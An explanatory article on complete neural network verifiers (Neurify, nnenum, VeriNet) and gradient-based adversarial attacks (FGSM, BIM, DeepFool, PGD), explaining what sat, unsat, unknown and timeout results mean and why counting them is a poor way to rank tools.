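# Comparing complete neural network verifiers with gradient-based attacks by their sat, unsat, unknown and timeout results

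## What do sat, unsat, unknown and timeout mean when a neural network is checked?

Neural network verification means trying to prove statements about how a trained neural network behaves. A proof covers every input in a stated range, including those nobody has tried, while accuracy on a test set describes only the inputs in that set. Engineers want this kind of assurance before they put a network into an aircraft or a car. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 hidden neurons, while earlier dedicated tools had handled 10 to 20. Such tools have been entered every year since 2020 in VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition.

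Two kinds of tools work on these problems. A verifier tries to prove that a network behaves as required and also looks for inputs on which it doesn't. A falsifier only looks for such inputs. The best-known falsifiers are adversarial attacks, which use the network's gradient (how its output responds to small changes in the input) to push an input towards a wrong answer. *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs* (Toledo, Shriver and colleagues, 2021) compares three verifiers (Neurify, nnenum and VeriNet) with four attacks (FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and PGD) on the same properties. Such a comparison produces a table of one-word results, but counting them is a poor way to rank the tools because they are not all the same kind of evidence. In particular, the four attacks cannot validly return unsat, which means that no violating input exists, because they only search for such inputs.

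### Networks, properties and violations

A verifier treats a trained network as a function N: ℝⁿ → ℝᵐ with fixed weights, which turns a list of n numbers into a list of m numbers. In an image classifier, the inputs are pixel values and the outputs are scores, one per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Most networks in this literature use the ReLU function, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so a network that uses it is piecewise linear. This means the input space divides into regions with flat sides, and N is a linear function plus a constant on each region.

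A safety property is a statement of the form

for all x: if x ∈ X, then N(x) ∈ Y,

where X is the input region and Y the allowed set of outputs. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, use the programmers' names for the two halves, pre-condition and post-condition. A violation, or counterexample, is an input in X whose output lies outside Y. One violation makes the property false.

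Robustness properties concern classifiers and require the same class throughout a region. In the usual local version the region is a small neighbourhood of one known input c:

‖x − c‖ ≤ ε implies argmax N(x) = argmax N(c),

where argmax picks the class with the highest score and ε is the size of the permitted change. Reachability properties put bounds on the output values themselves, so they also make sense for a network that outputs a speed or a steering angle. One of the ACAS Xu properties is of this kind. If the other aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while one's own aircraft flies at 1,145 or more, then the score for "clear of conflict" must be at most 1,500.

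*Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs* includes, in its appendix, properties for a classifier of clothing images. One of them requires, roughly, that whenever the network classifies an image as a sneaker, the sneaker score is closer to the sandal score than to the shirt score. The input region is every possible image, with each pixel anywhere between 0 and 1, and nearly all of those images are visual noise. The property still fits the general form, since Y can be the set of outputs for which either the top class is something else or the inequality holds. However, adversarial attacks are designed to find violations of robustness properties, so a property like this one has to be rewritten before they can be applied to it.

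A network with one input and one output is enough to see what the verdicts mean. Take

f(x) = 0.5 − x + 2 ReLU(x − 0.4) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.6), for x in [0, 1].

(On this interval x equals ReLU(x), so f is an ordinary network with one hidden layer of three neurons.) The value of f starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.1 at x = 0.4. There the first of the two written-out ReLUs switches on and makes f rise, reaching 0.3 at x = 0.6. The second then switches on and makes f fall to −0.1 at x = 1. The property "f(x) is above 0" is false, because f reaches zero at x = 0.9 and is negative after that. The property "f(x) is above −0.2" is true.

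### Why sat is the bad news

Sat and unsat are short for satisfiable and unsatisfiable. The terms come from logic solvers, which are programs that search for values that meet every constraint in a list. A safety property requires every input in X to have an output in Y, which is awkward to search for. The tools therefore work on its negation, that some x in X has an output outside Y, because a solver can search for such an x.

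For the first property of f, the constraints are 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and f(x) ≤ 0. The value x = 0.95 meets both, since f(0.95) = −0.05. The result is sat, which means the tool has found a violation. For the second property, the constraints are 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and f(x) ≤ −0.2. No number meets both, so the result is unsat and the property holds.

VNN-COMP builds this reversal into its shared file format, VNN-LIB, which borrows its conventions from logic solvers. Before 2020, every verifier had its own way of writing properties, according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026). Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the competition reads each specification as the definition of a counterexample. A robustness file therefore lists the ways the network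 could fail, one for each wrong class it could predict.

A sat result means that the network violates the property as written, which doesn't necessarily make the network unfit for use. Katz and colleagues checked 36 ACAS Xu networks against the requirement that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scored advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, and got sat on 35 of them. This behaviour later turned out to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so a network that has just advised a turn may continue to do so even when the other aircraft is far away.

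### Unknown, timeout and error

The other three outcomes all leave the question open, for different reasons.

Unknown means that the tool stopped by itself without finding a violation or a proof. For example, SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in the 2026 competition, first runs the PGD attack. If the attack fails, it computes bounds on the network's outputs, using a method that takes little compute but overestimates their range. If the bounds fall inside the allowed set, the property holds and SuperSimple returns unsat. Otherwise it returns unknown, because the property may be false or the bounds may be too loose, and it has no further step to determine which.

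Timeout means that the tool was still running when it reached its time limit. In the competition, an instance consists of one network, one property and one time limit. Whoever proposes a benchmark chooses the limits within a total budget, so a six-hour budget could cover six instances of an hour each or a hundred instances of 3.6 minutes each. A timeout at 3.6 minutes doesn't show what the same tool would have returned after an hour.

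Whether a failed attack is recorded as unknown or timeout can depend on how the experimenters ran it. In *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks*, Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021) ran FGSM, BIM and DeepFool once per problem, since these attacks involve no randomness and a second run would repeat the first. If the run found no violation, they recorded unknown. PGD starts from a random point, so they restarted it until it found a violation or reached the one-hour limit. A failed FGSM run therefore ends in unknown within moments, while PGD ends in timeout after an hour, although both results mean that the attack found no violation.

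Error covers crashes, exhausted memory and networks that a tool cannot read. In the experiments of Shriver and colleagues, the verifier Planet crashed on almost 20% of the problems. None of their verifiers could handle the structure of DroNet, a drone-steering network with more than 475,000 neurons. The gradient-based attacks BIM and PGD found violations of all ten properties tested on that network.

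VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct sat or unsat result, deducts 150 for a wrong one, and gives zero for unknown, timeout or error. This is reasonable for a contest that rewards answers, but readers can't tell from the score alone whether a tool ran out of time or never started.

### What it takes to establish each verdict

Two terms describe what a verifier promises. A sound verifier never reports unsat when a violation exists. A complete verifier always reaches sat or unsat if it has enough time and memory. (Logicians often use "sound" for both verdicts, as Katz and colleagues do. Here it covers unsat only, because a reported violation is something anybody can check.)

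Neither soundness nor completeness is worth much alone. A program that always prints "unknown" is sound. Completeness assumes unlimited resources, so a complete verifier with a five-minute limit can time out on every instance. SuperSimple is incomplete by design. The ERAN verifier, in the configuration that Shriver and colleagues used, concentrates on proofs and found no violations on any benchmark.

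Sat and unsat need very different evidence.

| Evidence | Does it establish sat? | Does it establish unsat? |
|---|---|---|
| One input in the region whose output, on checking, lies outside the allowed set | Yes | No, it rules unsat out |
| Any number of searches that found no violation | No | No |
| An argument that covers every input in the region | No, it rules sat out | Yes |

The middle row matters for attacks. Suppose someone tests "f(x) is above 0" at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.8. All nine inputs pass, but the property is false. Testing more inputs would help here, but violations can easily be made harder to find. The property "f(x) is above −0.099" fails only from x = 0.999 onwards, which is a thousandth of the interval, so a hundred random inputs would miss the violation about nine times in ten. Attacks search far more cleverly than this, but they still examine one input at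 a time, so they can never check every input in a region that contains infinitely many.

By contrast, we can prove that f(x) is above −0.2 for every x from 0 to 1. On the interval from 0 to 0.4, f equals 0.5 − x. From 0.4 to 0.6 it equals x − 0.3, and from 0.6 to 1 it equals 0.9 − x. A linear function on an interval takes its smallest value at one of the two ends, so the smallest value of f must be among f(0), f(0.4), f(0.6) and f(1), which are 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 and −0.1. The minimum is −0.1, so the property holds. This took four evaluations of f, fewer than the failed test above, but it is a proof because the fact about linear functions covers every other input.

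An attack cannot prove unsat, because failing to find a counterexample does not show that none exists. A falsifier can still be programmed to report it. SobolBox, another entry in the 2026 competition, samples the network and optimises from the most promising samples, then reports unsat if no output within the range it has found would violate the property. Its own description in the report by Ladner and colleagues calls these results "high-confidence but unsound", because the true range may be wider than the range it has found.

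On the two properties of f, sound tools could return the following. Any of them might also end in error.

| Tool | "f(x) is above 0" (false) | "f(x) is above −0.2" (true) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete verifier | sat, or timeout if the limit is too short | unsat, or timeout if the limit is too short |
| Incomplete verifier that also searches for violations | sat, unknown or timeout | unsat, unknown or timeout |
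| Attack that runs once | sat, unknown or timeout | unknown or timeout |
| Attack that restarts until the limit | sat or timeout | timeout |

When a property is true, a perfect attack and a useless one produce the same result, because there is no counterexample to find. If every property in a benchmark is true, the number of violations found can't distinguish good attacks from bad ones, and a verifier that proves every property will look far better than any attack.

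### Why there is always a time limit that is too short

Deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly, meaning in polynomial time. NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class. No known algorithm solves every instance of one in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

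The original argument by Katz and colleagues had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. A violating input can serve as a certificate for sat only if it can be written down with reasonably few digits. Inputs are lists of real numbers, and the 2017 proof did not show that such a short violation exists whenever there is a violation at all. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off as the certificate. Once these are fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming, which has fast algorithms, can determine whether a violation exists in that case. It follows that whenever a violation exists, there is one short enough to write down.

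The NP-hardness proof encodes a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, as a network, so that a violation exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The inputs must act as truth values, 1 for true and 0 for false. Katz and colleagues added a small component meant to reject inputs not close to 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange point out that it also accepts every number in between. Their replacement computes |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only at 0 and 1. They also showed that the problem stays hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, so the difficulty does not depend on depth.

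The running time of a complete check depends on the number of ReLUs and the number of inputs. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ on-off combinations. For an ACAS Xu network, which has 300 ReLUs, that is a 91-digit number. In f, two ReLUs can change state, which gives four combinations. One is impossible, because x cannot be both below 0.4 and above 0.6, and the other three are the pieces of the proof above. Going through every linear piece takes time that grows like n^((ℓ−1)d) for a network with ℓ layers, at most n neurons per hidden layer and d inputs. With one hidden layer of 300 neurons, that expression is 300 for one input and about 2.4 trillion for five. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove that no method can do essentially better in the worst case, under a common assumption about how hard 3-SAT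 is.

No fixed time limit is therefore long enough for every instance, and even a well-built complete verifier can time out. A fast attack that never missed a violation would solve an NP-complete problem quickly, so every fast attack presumably misses some.

Worst-case theory does not give the time for a particular instance, and times vary widely in practice. For one ACAS Xu property, Katz and colleagues obtained 42 proofs in 28,156 seconds, an average of about eleven minutes each. Another property took 50 hours on a single network of the same size, and on a third their tool timed out. They also ran 25 robustness checks on one network, using five inputs and five neighbourhood sizes. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds for the smallest neighbourhood and 14,560 seconds, or about four hours, for the largest. With a one-hour limit, three of the 25 checks would have timed out, and all three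 were proofs. The tool found every violation in that set within an hour. But violations can also take hours to find. On another ACAS Xu property, the same tool needed just over 11 hours to find one.

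## How do Neurify, nnenum and VeriNet search, and why do they run out of time?

Neurify, nnenum and VeriNet share a basic procedure called branch and bound. The tool first computes bounds on the network's output that hold for every input in the region. If every output within those bounds is allowed, the property is true and the tool reports unsat. Otherwise the tool splits the problem into smaller cases, on which it can compute tighter bounds, and repeats the process on each. It reports unsat once it has proved every case, and sat as soon as it finds a violation in any case.

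If a run reaches its time limit at any point in this loop, the result is a timeout. Errors mostly have other causes, such as a layer the tool can't process or a list of waiting cases that fills the memory.

### Bounding and splitting on a small example

Take again the function

f(x) = 0.5 − x + 2 ReLU(x − 0.4) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.6), for x in [0, 1],

and the property "f(x) is above 0", which fails from x = 0.9 onwards. The simplest bounds come from interval arithmetic, which works with ranges in place of numbers. As x goes from 0 to 1, the term 0.5 − x lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the first ReLU between 0 and 0.6, and the second between 0 and 0.4. Adding these up with their weights puts f(x) in [−1.3, 1.7]. This range includes positive and negative numbers, so it decides nothing.

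The true range of f is [−0.1, 0.5]. Interval arithmetic gives a wider range because it treats the three terms as if each had its own x. f could reach −1.3 only if x were 1 in the first and third terms and at most 0.4 in the second.

Splitting removes this slack. The input to the first ReLU, x − 0.4, is negative for some x in the region and positive for others, which makes the neuron unstable. The second ReLU is unstable too. To split on a neuron, the tool analyzes the inputs that switch it on separately from those that leave it off. The ReLU equals its input in the first case and zero in the second, so it no longer causes any error. Splitting on both neurons gives the three linear pieces of f.

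| Case | f(x) in this case | Smallest value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| x from 0 to 0.4, both ReLUs off | 0.5 − x | 0.1 | proved |
| x from 0.4 to 0.6, only the first on | x − 0.3 | 0.1 | proved |
| x from 0.6 to 1, both on | 0.9 − x | −0.1 | violation at x = 1 |

A tool that works through the table from top to bottom reports sat after the third case. If it runs out of time after the second, it reports timeout, although the next case contains a violation. The timeout result also doesn't show that the tool had already proved the property for 60% of the region.

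### Why the number of cases explodes

Each unstable neuron can double the number of cases, so n of them can produce up to 2ⁿ. A tool that processed a thousand cases per second could go through every combination of 21 unstable neurons in one hour, but would need twelve days for 30. Doubling the time limit would let it handle only one more neuron.

Verifiers can finish on larger networks because they rarely have to split every neuron. If the bounds prove a case after five splits, the tool doesn't have to split the remaining neurons in that case. Tighter bounds therefore save far more time than they take to compute, as long as they let the tool prove cases after fewer splits.

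The size of the input region also matters, because it determines which neurons are unstable. If we restrict x to between 0 and 0.3, both ReLUs stay off and f(x) is 0.5 − x. This never falls below 0.2, so the tool proves the property without splitting.

### Neurify: linear bounds and linear programs

Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, designed Neurify to lose less information than interval arithmetic does. For every neuron, Neurify stores two linear formulas in the network's inputs, one that never exceeds the neuron's value and one that never falls below it. Stable neurons need no approximation. For an unstable neuron whose input z lies between l (negative) and u (positive), Neurify replaces the ReLU with a band between two parallel lines:

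u/(u − l) · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l).

Wang and colleagues call this symbolic linear relaxation. In f, the first ReLU has l = −0.4 and u = 0.6, so it lies between 0.6x − 0.24 and 0.6x. The second lies between 0.4x − 0.24 and 0.4x. Putting these into f gives

0.02 − 0.6x ≤ f(x) ≤ 0.98 − 0.6x.

On [0, 1], f(x) therefore lies between −0.58 and 0.98, a range about half as wide as the one from interval arithmetic. Wang and colleagues tested three networks for MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, and found output ranges that were on average less than half as wide as with interval arithmetic.

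Neurify then passes the formulas to a linear programming solver, which looks for an input that meets a set of linear constraints. For f, the constraints are 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and 0.02 − 0.6x ≤ 0. If no input met them, the property would be proved and the result would be unsat. Here every x from 1/30 to 1 meets them, so the solver returns one of these as a candidate, and Neurify runs the actual network on it. The candidate x = 1 gives f(1) = −0.1, a violation, so the result is sat without any splitting. The candidate x = 1/30 gives about 0.47, so it is spurious. It meets the constraints only because the lower bound is loose. Even on this small function, the time Neurify takes to find a violation depends on which candidate the solver returns.

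After finding a spurious counterexample candidate, Neurify splits on an unstable neuron, prioritizing those whose input z has a large effect on the output, as measured by the gradient. It adds the constraint z > 0 to one copy of the problem and z ≤ 0 to the other, and solves both. Wang and colleagues call this step directed constraint refinement.

They also measured how much splitting contributes. On a convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, they tested 100 images and let every pixel change by up to 5 (pixel values run from 0 to 255). Linear bounds alone left 58 images undecided, and splitting reduced that to 12. When pixels could change by up to 25, the bounds alone decided none of the images, while splitting settled 55, all of them violations. Splitting therefore helps with sat results as well as proofs, because it tightens the bounds and so fewer of the solver's candidate counterexamples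 are spurious.

ReluVal, an earlier tool from the same group, instead split the range of one input in half at each step. This works well for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs. An MNIST image has 784, and halving the range of one pixel barely changes the bounds. Wang and colleagues report that splitting on neurons let Neurify verify up to 65% more cases.

Neurify timed out more often on larger networks. Wang and colleagues checked 500 properties on each of three fully connected MNIST networks, with a limit of one hour. Neurify timed out on none of the properties for the network with 48 ReLUs, 35 for the one with 100, and 137 for the one with 1,024. Among 97 properties that Neurify had proved, they found that the running time rose exponentially with the depth of splitting.

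Timeouts can be most common for medium-sized regions. On the convolutional network, Neurify decided all 100 images when pixels could change by 1, 10 when they could change by 10, and 55 when they could change by 25. Proofs are easy in small regions because few neurons are unstable, and violations in large regions are common enough for the solver to find one. Medium-sized regions are hardest because the bounds are already loose but violations are still rare or absent.

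Neurify handles fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks. The region can limit the change to each input, the total change or the Euclidean distance, or describe changes in brightness or contrast. In theory Neurify is complete for these networks, because the bounds become exact once it has split on every unstable neuron, but the program doesn't always split on all of them. Henriksen and Lomuscio (2020), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, ran it on the same 4,804-ReLU network and found that it started splitting at the fully connected layers and skipped the convolutional ones before them. With a pixel change of 5, it stopped without an answer on 11 of 50 images and reported "underflow". These 11 results count as unknown, and more time would not have helped.

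### nnenum: exact sets along every path

Neurify starts with an approximation and refines it, whereas the method behind nnenum is exact from the start. *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, Tran and colleagues, 2020) describes this method, which runs the network on a whole set of inputs at once, one neuron at a time. If a neuron's input has the same sign throughout the set, the method applies the ReLU and moves on. Otherwise, it splits the set in two where the neuron's input is zero and continues with each part. Each set that reaches the output has followed one path, meaning one combination of ReLUs that are on and off.

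This requires a way to store sets that makes both cutting and multiplying by weights cheap. nnenum uses star sets, which have the form

{ c + Gα : α ∈ P },

where c is a vector, G a matrix and P a region with flat sides. A layer with weights W and biases b turns c into Wc + b and G into WG, and leaves P alone. A cut adds one linear constraint to P.

For f, α is the input x itself and P starts as [0, 1]. The first ReLU splits P into [0, 0.4] and [0.4, 1]. The second ReLU is always off on [0, 0.4], so that piece isn't split again, but it splits [0.4, 1] at 0.6. This gives three paths, one fewer than the upper bound of 2² = 4 for two ReLUs. Bak and colleagues note that in many practical problems the number of paths is far below the upper bound.

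At the end of each path, a linear program checks whether the set contains a forbidden output. On the path with P = [0.6, 1], the output is 0.9 − α, and the solver can return α = 1. This point is a real violation because α is the original input and the set is exact. The exact method therefore never produces spurious candidates. The result is sat if any path ends in a forbidden output, and unsat if the tool has followed all paths without finding one. The published algorithm has no step that returns unknown, so if it doesn't finish, the result is a timeout or an error.

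Exactness requires solving many linear programs. To check whether a neuron is unstable, the tool computes the smallest and largest values of the neuron's input over the set, and for a star set each value requires a linear program. If P is a simple box, the set is a zonotope, and a short sum gives both values. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) also says that optimisation over star sets takes much more computation than over zonotopes. However, zonotopes are always symmetric around their centre, so they generally can't represent what remains of a set after a cut.

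nnenum therefore came to use both. According to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021), it combined three types of zonotopes with star sets that approximate each unstable ReLU by a triangle. If y is the output of the ReLU and z its input, the triangle consists of the points with y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). It is the smallest convex shape that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u, and it lies inside Neurify's band. For f, triangles give a lower bound of −0.22, compared with −0.58 from the bands and a true minimum of −0.1.

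With such an approximation, nnenum can pass one set through many unstable neurons without cutting it. If the enlarged output set contains no forbidden outputs, the tool has verified all the paths inside it at once. If it contains some, they may exist only in the approximation, and the tool can go back to exact cutting. nnenum therefore remains complete for ReLU networks, even though most of its speed comes from incomplete methods.

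Bak and colleagues tested the exact method on four ACAS Xu properties across all 45 networks. Their optimised version solved all 180 instances on a laptop, each in under ten minutes, and they describe it as the first to do so. These networks are small, so the result is weak evidence of how the method performs on image classifiers.

The 2020 version of nnenum covered fully connected ReLU networks, with input regions and forbidden outputs described by linear constraints. It added support for convolutional layers by the 2021 competition, and for max-pooling layers, which keep the largest of several neighbouring values, a year later. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) explains that nnenum rewrote max-pooling layers as several ReLU layers, using code from DNNV, a toolkit that runs many verifiers on one property format. This let it analyse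 VGGNET, a much larger image classifier. Whether nnenum analyses a network or returns an error can therefore depend on the version used. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists new bounding methods among that year's additions, including linear lower and upper bounds similar in kind to Neurify's.

### VeriNet: choosing the split and attacking from the candidate

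VeriNet uses the bounding method of a later version of Neurify. The method gives each neuron one linear formula and a list of errors, which are the amounts by which each earlier unstable neuron could shift the result. For f, the formula is 0.5 − 0.6x. The first ReLU could raise the true value above this by up to 0.48, and the second could lower it by up to 0.48. Subtracting the second error gives 0.02 − 0.6x, the same lower bound as before.

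The list shows which neuron makes the bound loose. To prove that f(x) is above 0, the tool needs a higher lower bound, and only the second ReLU lowers that bound. Henriksen and Lomuscio turn this into an impact score, and VeriNet splits on the neuron with the highest score, regardless of layer. Ranking by gradient could not distinguish the two ReLUs in f, since both have a weight of size 2.

The choice of which ReLU to split affects how much a single split can prove. If VeriNet splits on the second ReLU, the lower bound for x up to 0.6 becomes 0.02 + 0.2x. This is always positive, so one split proves 60% of the region even though the first ReLU is still approximated. If a tool instead split on the first ReLU and kept its approximation of the second, the lower bound would drop to −0.22 on both sides of the split, and neither case would be proved.

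Like Neurify, VeriNet passes its bounds to a linear programming solver, one wrong class at a time. If the solver finds no candidate for any class, the case is proved. If it returns one, VeriNet runs the network on it, and a genuine violation ends the search with sat. If the candidate is spurious, VeriNet starts a gradient search from that point before splitting. This search repeatedly changes the input, within the region, to shrink the gap between the correct class's score and the wrong one's. VeriNet checks the network's output after every step. If it finds no violation before progress stalls or the search reaches a fixed number of steps, it splits.

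This search is an adversarial attack that starts from a point the solver chooses. On f, suppose it starts from the spurious candidate x = 1/30. Small steps downhill lead to x = 0.4, where f is 0.1 and begins to rise, so the search gets stuck above zero. VeriNet then splits at 0.6. In the right-hand case, the next candidate is at about 0.68 or higher, and from there f falls to −0.1, so the same search finds a violation. Splitting both tightens the bounds and gives the attack new starting points.

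Henriksen and Lomuscio ran VeriNet and Neurify on three fully connected MNIST networks with a limit of one hour. Of the 1,344 cases they included, 810 were safe, 453 had violations and 81 timed out in both tools. VeriNet found each of the 453 violations in less than a second and had to split for only one of them, while Neurify timed out on several. These sat results therefore show that VeriNet's candidates and gradient search were effective, but give almost no evidence of how well it can search by splitting.

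VeriNet accepts fully connected and convolutional layers, batch normalisation, and the activations ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. It is sound for all three activations but complete only for ReLU networks. Any piece of a sigmoid or tanh curve is still curved after a split, so the tool may never get exact bounds. Besides safe, unsafe and timeout, VeriNet can return "underflow", an unknown result that is possible even though the tool is complete in theory. It means that VeriNet has split on every neuron and limited numerical precision still prevents an answer.

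The largest network in the paper had 56,384 ReLUs and classified small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. For the smallest pixel change, 0.05, VeriNet proved 49 of the 50 images safe and found a violation for the other. For a change of 1, it found violations for 23 images, proved none safe and left 27 undecided. VeriNet could therefore verify this network only for small pixel changes.

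### What an attack inside a verifier does to a comparison

nnenum also contains an adversarial search, and users can switch it off. Khedr, Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *PEREGRINN*, did so when they compared their own verifier, PEREGRiNN, with nnenum, Neurify and two other tools on 300 MNIST problems. They counted 206 solved problems for PEREGRiNN and 172 for nnenum. PEREGRiNN's design includes an opening search of its own, which tests random inputs for violations. Some of the gap may therefore come from the setting, although random sampling is a weak way to search 784 dimensions.

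The setting matters even more when the other tools in the comparison are attacks. With the search on, a sat result from nnenum may come from its attack, before the exact method starts. Finding similar numbers of violations with nnenum and PGD may then only show that two attacks have similar strength. With the search off, every sat result comes from the verifier's own analysis, so the count shows whether this analysis finds violations that gradient-based attacks miss. The number of proofs should change much less, since the attack only takes some of the time.

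An experiment meant to help people choose which verifier to install should leave the verifier's own gradient search on, because that is how people will use it. The search should be switched off to test whether case splitting adds anything to gradient search, which for VeriNet would mean removing a step from the main loop. Neurify's published algorithm has no gradient attack and only tests the points that its solver returns.

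Wang and colleagues took 60 MNIST properties for which Neurify had found violations and ran the Carlini-Wagner attack, another gradient-based method, on each. The attack found violations for 47% of the properties with 20 random starting points and 43% with five. A gradient attack with 20 starts can therefore miss about half of a set of known violations. The experiment can't show that Neurify finds more violations overall, because it excluded properties for which only the attack would have found violations.

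*Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (Das, Mohalik and colleagues, 2021) presents a falsifier, which looks for violations without trying to prove safety. It samples inputs and narrows the region around the most promising ones, without using gradients. On 45 ACAS Xu networks and 10 properties, it found a violation in every instance where the other tools had reported one, and in most of those it was faster than nnenum and Neurify. These networks have only five inputs, so sampling can cover the region fairly well, and the result may not carry over to images. Still, unlike a verifier, a falsifier spends no time computing bounds for the safe parts of the region.

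### Ordering the cases so that violations surface earlier

A verifier can reduce this disadvantage by first checking the cases that seem most likely to contain a violation. The order matters mainly when the property is false, because the run ends once the verifier finds one violation. If the property is true, the verifier must rule out a violation in every case.

Bak and colleagues tested their method with two search orders. Breadth-first search advances all sets through the network together, while depth-first search follows one path to the output before returning to the others. On the 180 ACAS Xu instances, breadth-first search solved about 90 within ten minutes and depth-first search solved about 120. Most of the gain came from false properties, and the two orders took similar time on true ones. Depth-first search also needs less memory because fewer sets are waiting at any moment.

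Depth-first search still picks its path without regard to where a violation is likely. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, propose a tool called ABONN that estimates this for each case. It uses the lower bound p on how far the outputs are from breaking the property. If p is positive, the case is proved and ABONN drops it. If p is negative and the candidate input is spurious, the case gets the score

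λ · depth / K + (1 − λ) · p / p_min,

where depth is the number of splits so far, K the number of ReLUs in the network, and p_min the lowest bound. The second term favours cases that are far from being proved. The first favours cases after many splits, because their bounds contain less error, so a bound that is still negative is more likely to reflect a real violation. By default λ is 0.5, which gives both terms equal weight.

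In the paper's small example, the whole problem has a bound of −2.7 and a spurious candidate. Splitting it gives two cases with bounds of −2.52 and −2.65. A breadth-first search splits both before reaching the violation. ABONN continues with the −2.65 case and finds the violation under it without analysing the two cases under −2.52. Because the scores are only estimates, ABONN also gives a bonus to branches it has rarely visited. This rule comes from Monte Carlo tree search, a method for exploring trees too large to search completely.

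Fukuda and colleagues tested ABONN on 552 robustness problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. They compared it with a breadth-first version that used the same bounds and the same rule for choosing neurons, and with α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier. Adding up their results by dataset gives these numbers of solved problems:

| Networks | Problems | Breadth-first | α,β-CROWN | ABONN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
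| Two fully connected MNIST networks | 216 | 154 | 139 | 149 |
| Three convolutional CIFAR-10 networks | 336 | 76 | 110 | 248 |

The new order solved slightly fewer problems than breadth-first search on MNIST but more than three times as many on CIFAR-10. The largest reported speed-ups were 15.2 times on MNIST and 24.7 times on CIFAR-10.

For two of the networks, Fukuda and colleagues also looked at false and true properties separately. On the smaller MNIST network, ABONN was better on false properties and about equal on true ones, as expected. On the deepest CIFAR-10 network, it was also faster on true properties, which surprised them. They suspect that visiting the cases in a different order led the splitting rule to choose better neurons, so fewer cases were needed.

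Two choices in the experiment probably exaggerate ABONN's advantage. The experiment compared it with breadth-first search, which is a weak baseline on false properties, as the ACAS Xu results had shown five years earlier. A depth-first version would have been a harder test. The researchers also picked problems of medium difficulty, judged by how many cases the breadth-first version generated, so the experiment underrepresents easy problems, where search order hardly matters.

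*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Fukuda and colleagues, 2025) presents Oliva, a related tool that also orders cases by how likely they are to contain a violation. Across 690 problems, Oliva was up to 25 times faster than existing approaches on MNIST and up to 75 times faster on CIFAR-10, according to the ECOOP (2025) conference programme. These are maximum speedups, so a typical problem gains less.

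## How do FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and PGD search, and how can they test a general safety property?

FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and PGD search without computing bounds. Each computes the network's gradient at one input and uses it to choose another input on which the network should do worse. They differ in how far they move, how many moves they make and where they start.

FGSM, BIM and PGD try to increase a loss J(x, y), which measures how wrong the network is on input x when the correct class is y. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability the network gives to class y. Each entry of the gradient ∇ₓJ(x, y) is the rate at which the loss changes as one input value increases. The attacks use this gradient to change the input and keep the weights fixed, whereas training uses the gradient with respect to the weights to lower the loss.

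The example function f has no classes, so we define two, a right class with score f(x) and a wrong class with score 0. The classifier is correct as long as f(x) is above 0, which is the property to test, and raising the loss means lowering f. The region is [0, 1], and the violations start at x = 0.9. Suppose each attack starts at x = 0.5, where f is 0.2 and has a slope of 1.

### FGSM: one large step

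Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It makes a single move:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)).

Here x is the starting input, x′ is the result and ε is the step size. The sign function turns each positive entry of the gradient into 1 and each negative entry into −1, so every input number changes by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

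If the scores are linear in the input, no change of at most ε per number does more damage than FGSM's. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated this on logistic regression, which has a single linear layer. Their model told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1) raised that to 99%. FGSM also worked on networks that are only roughly linear. A deeper MNIST network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, although this fell to 17.9% after Goodfellow and colleagues trained it on FGSM examples.

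One FGSM step can change the score a lot because an image has many pixels. If the weights of a linear score have average magnitude m, changing each of the n inputs by ε can shift the score by εmn. For an MNIST image, n is 784, so small shifts can add up to a large one. The function f has only one input, so FGSM doesn't have this advantage there.

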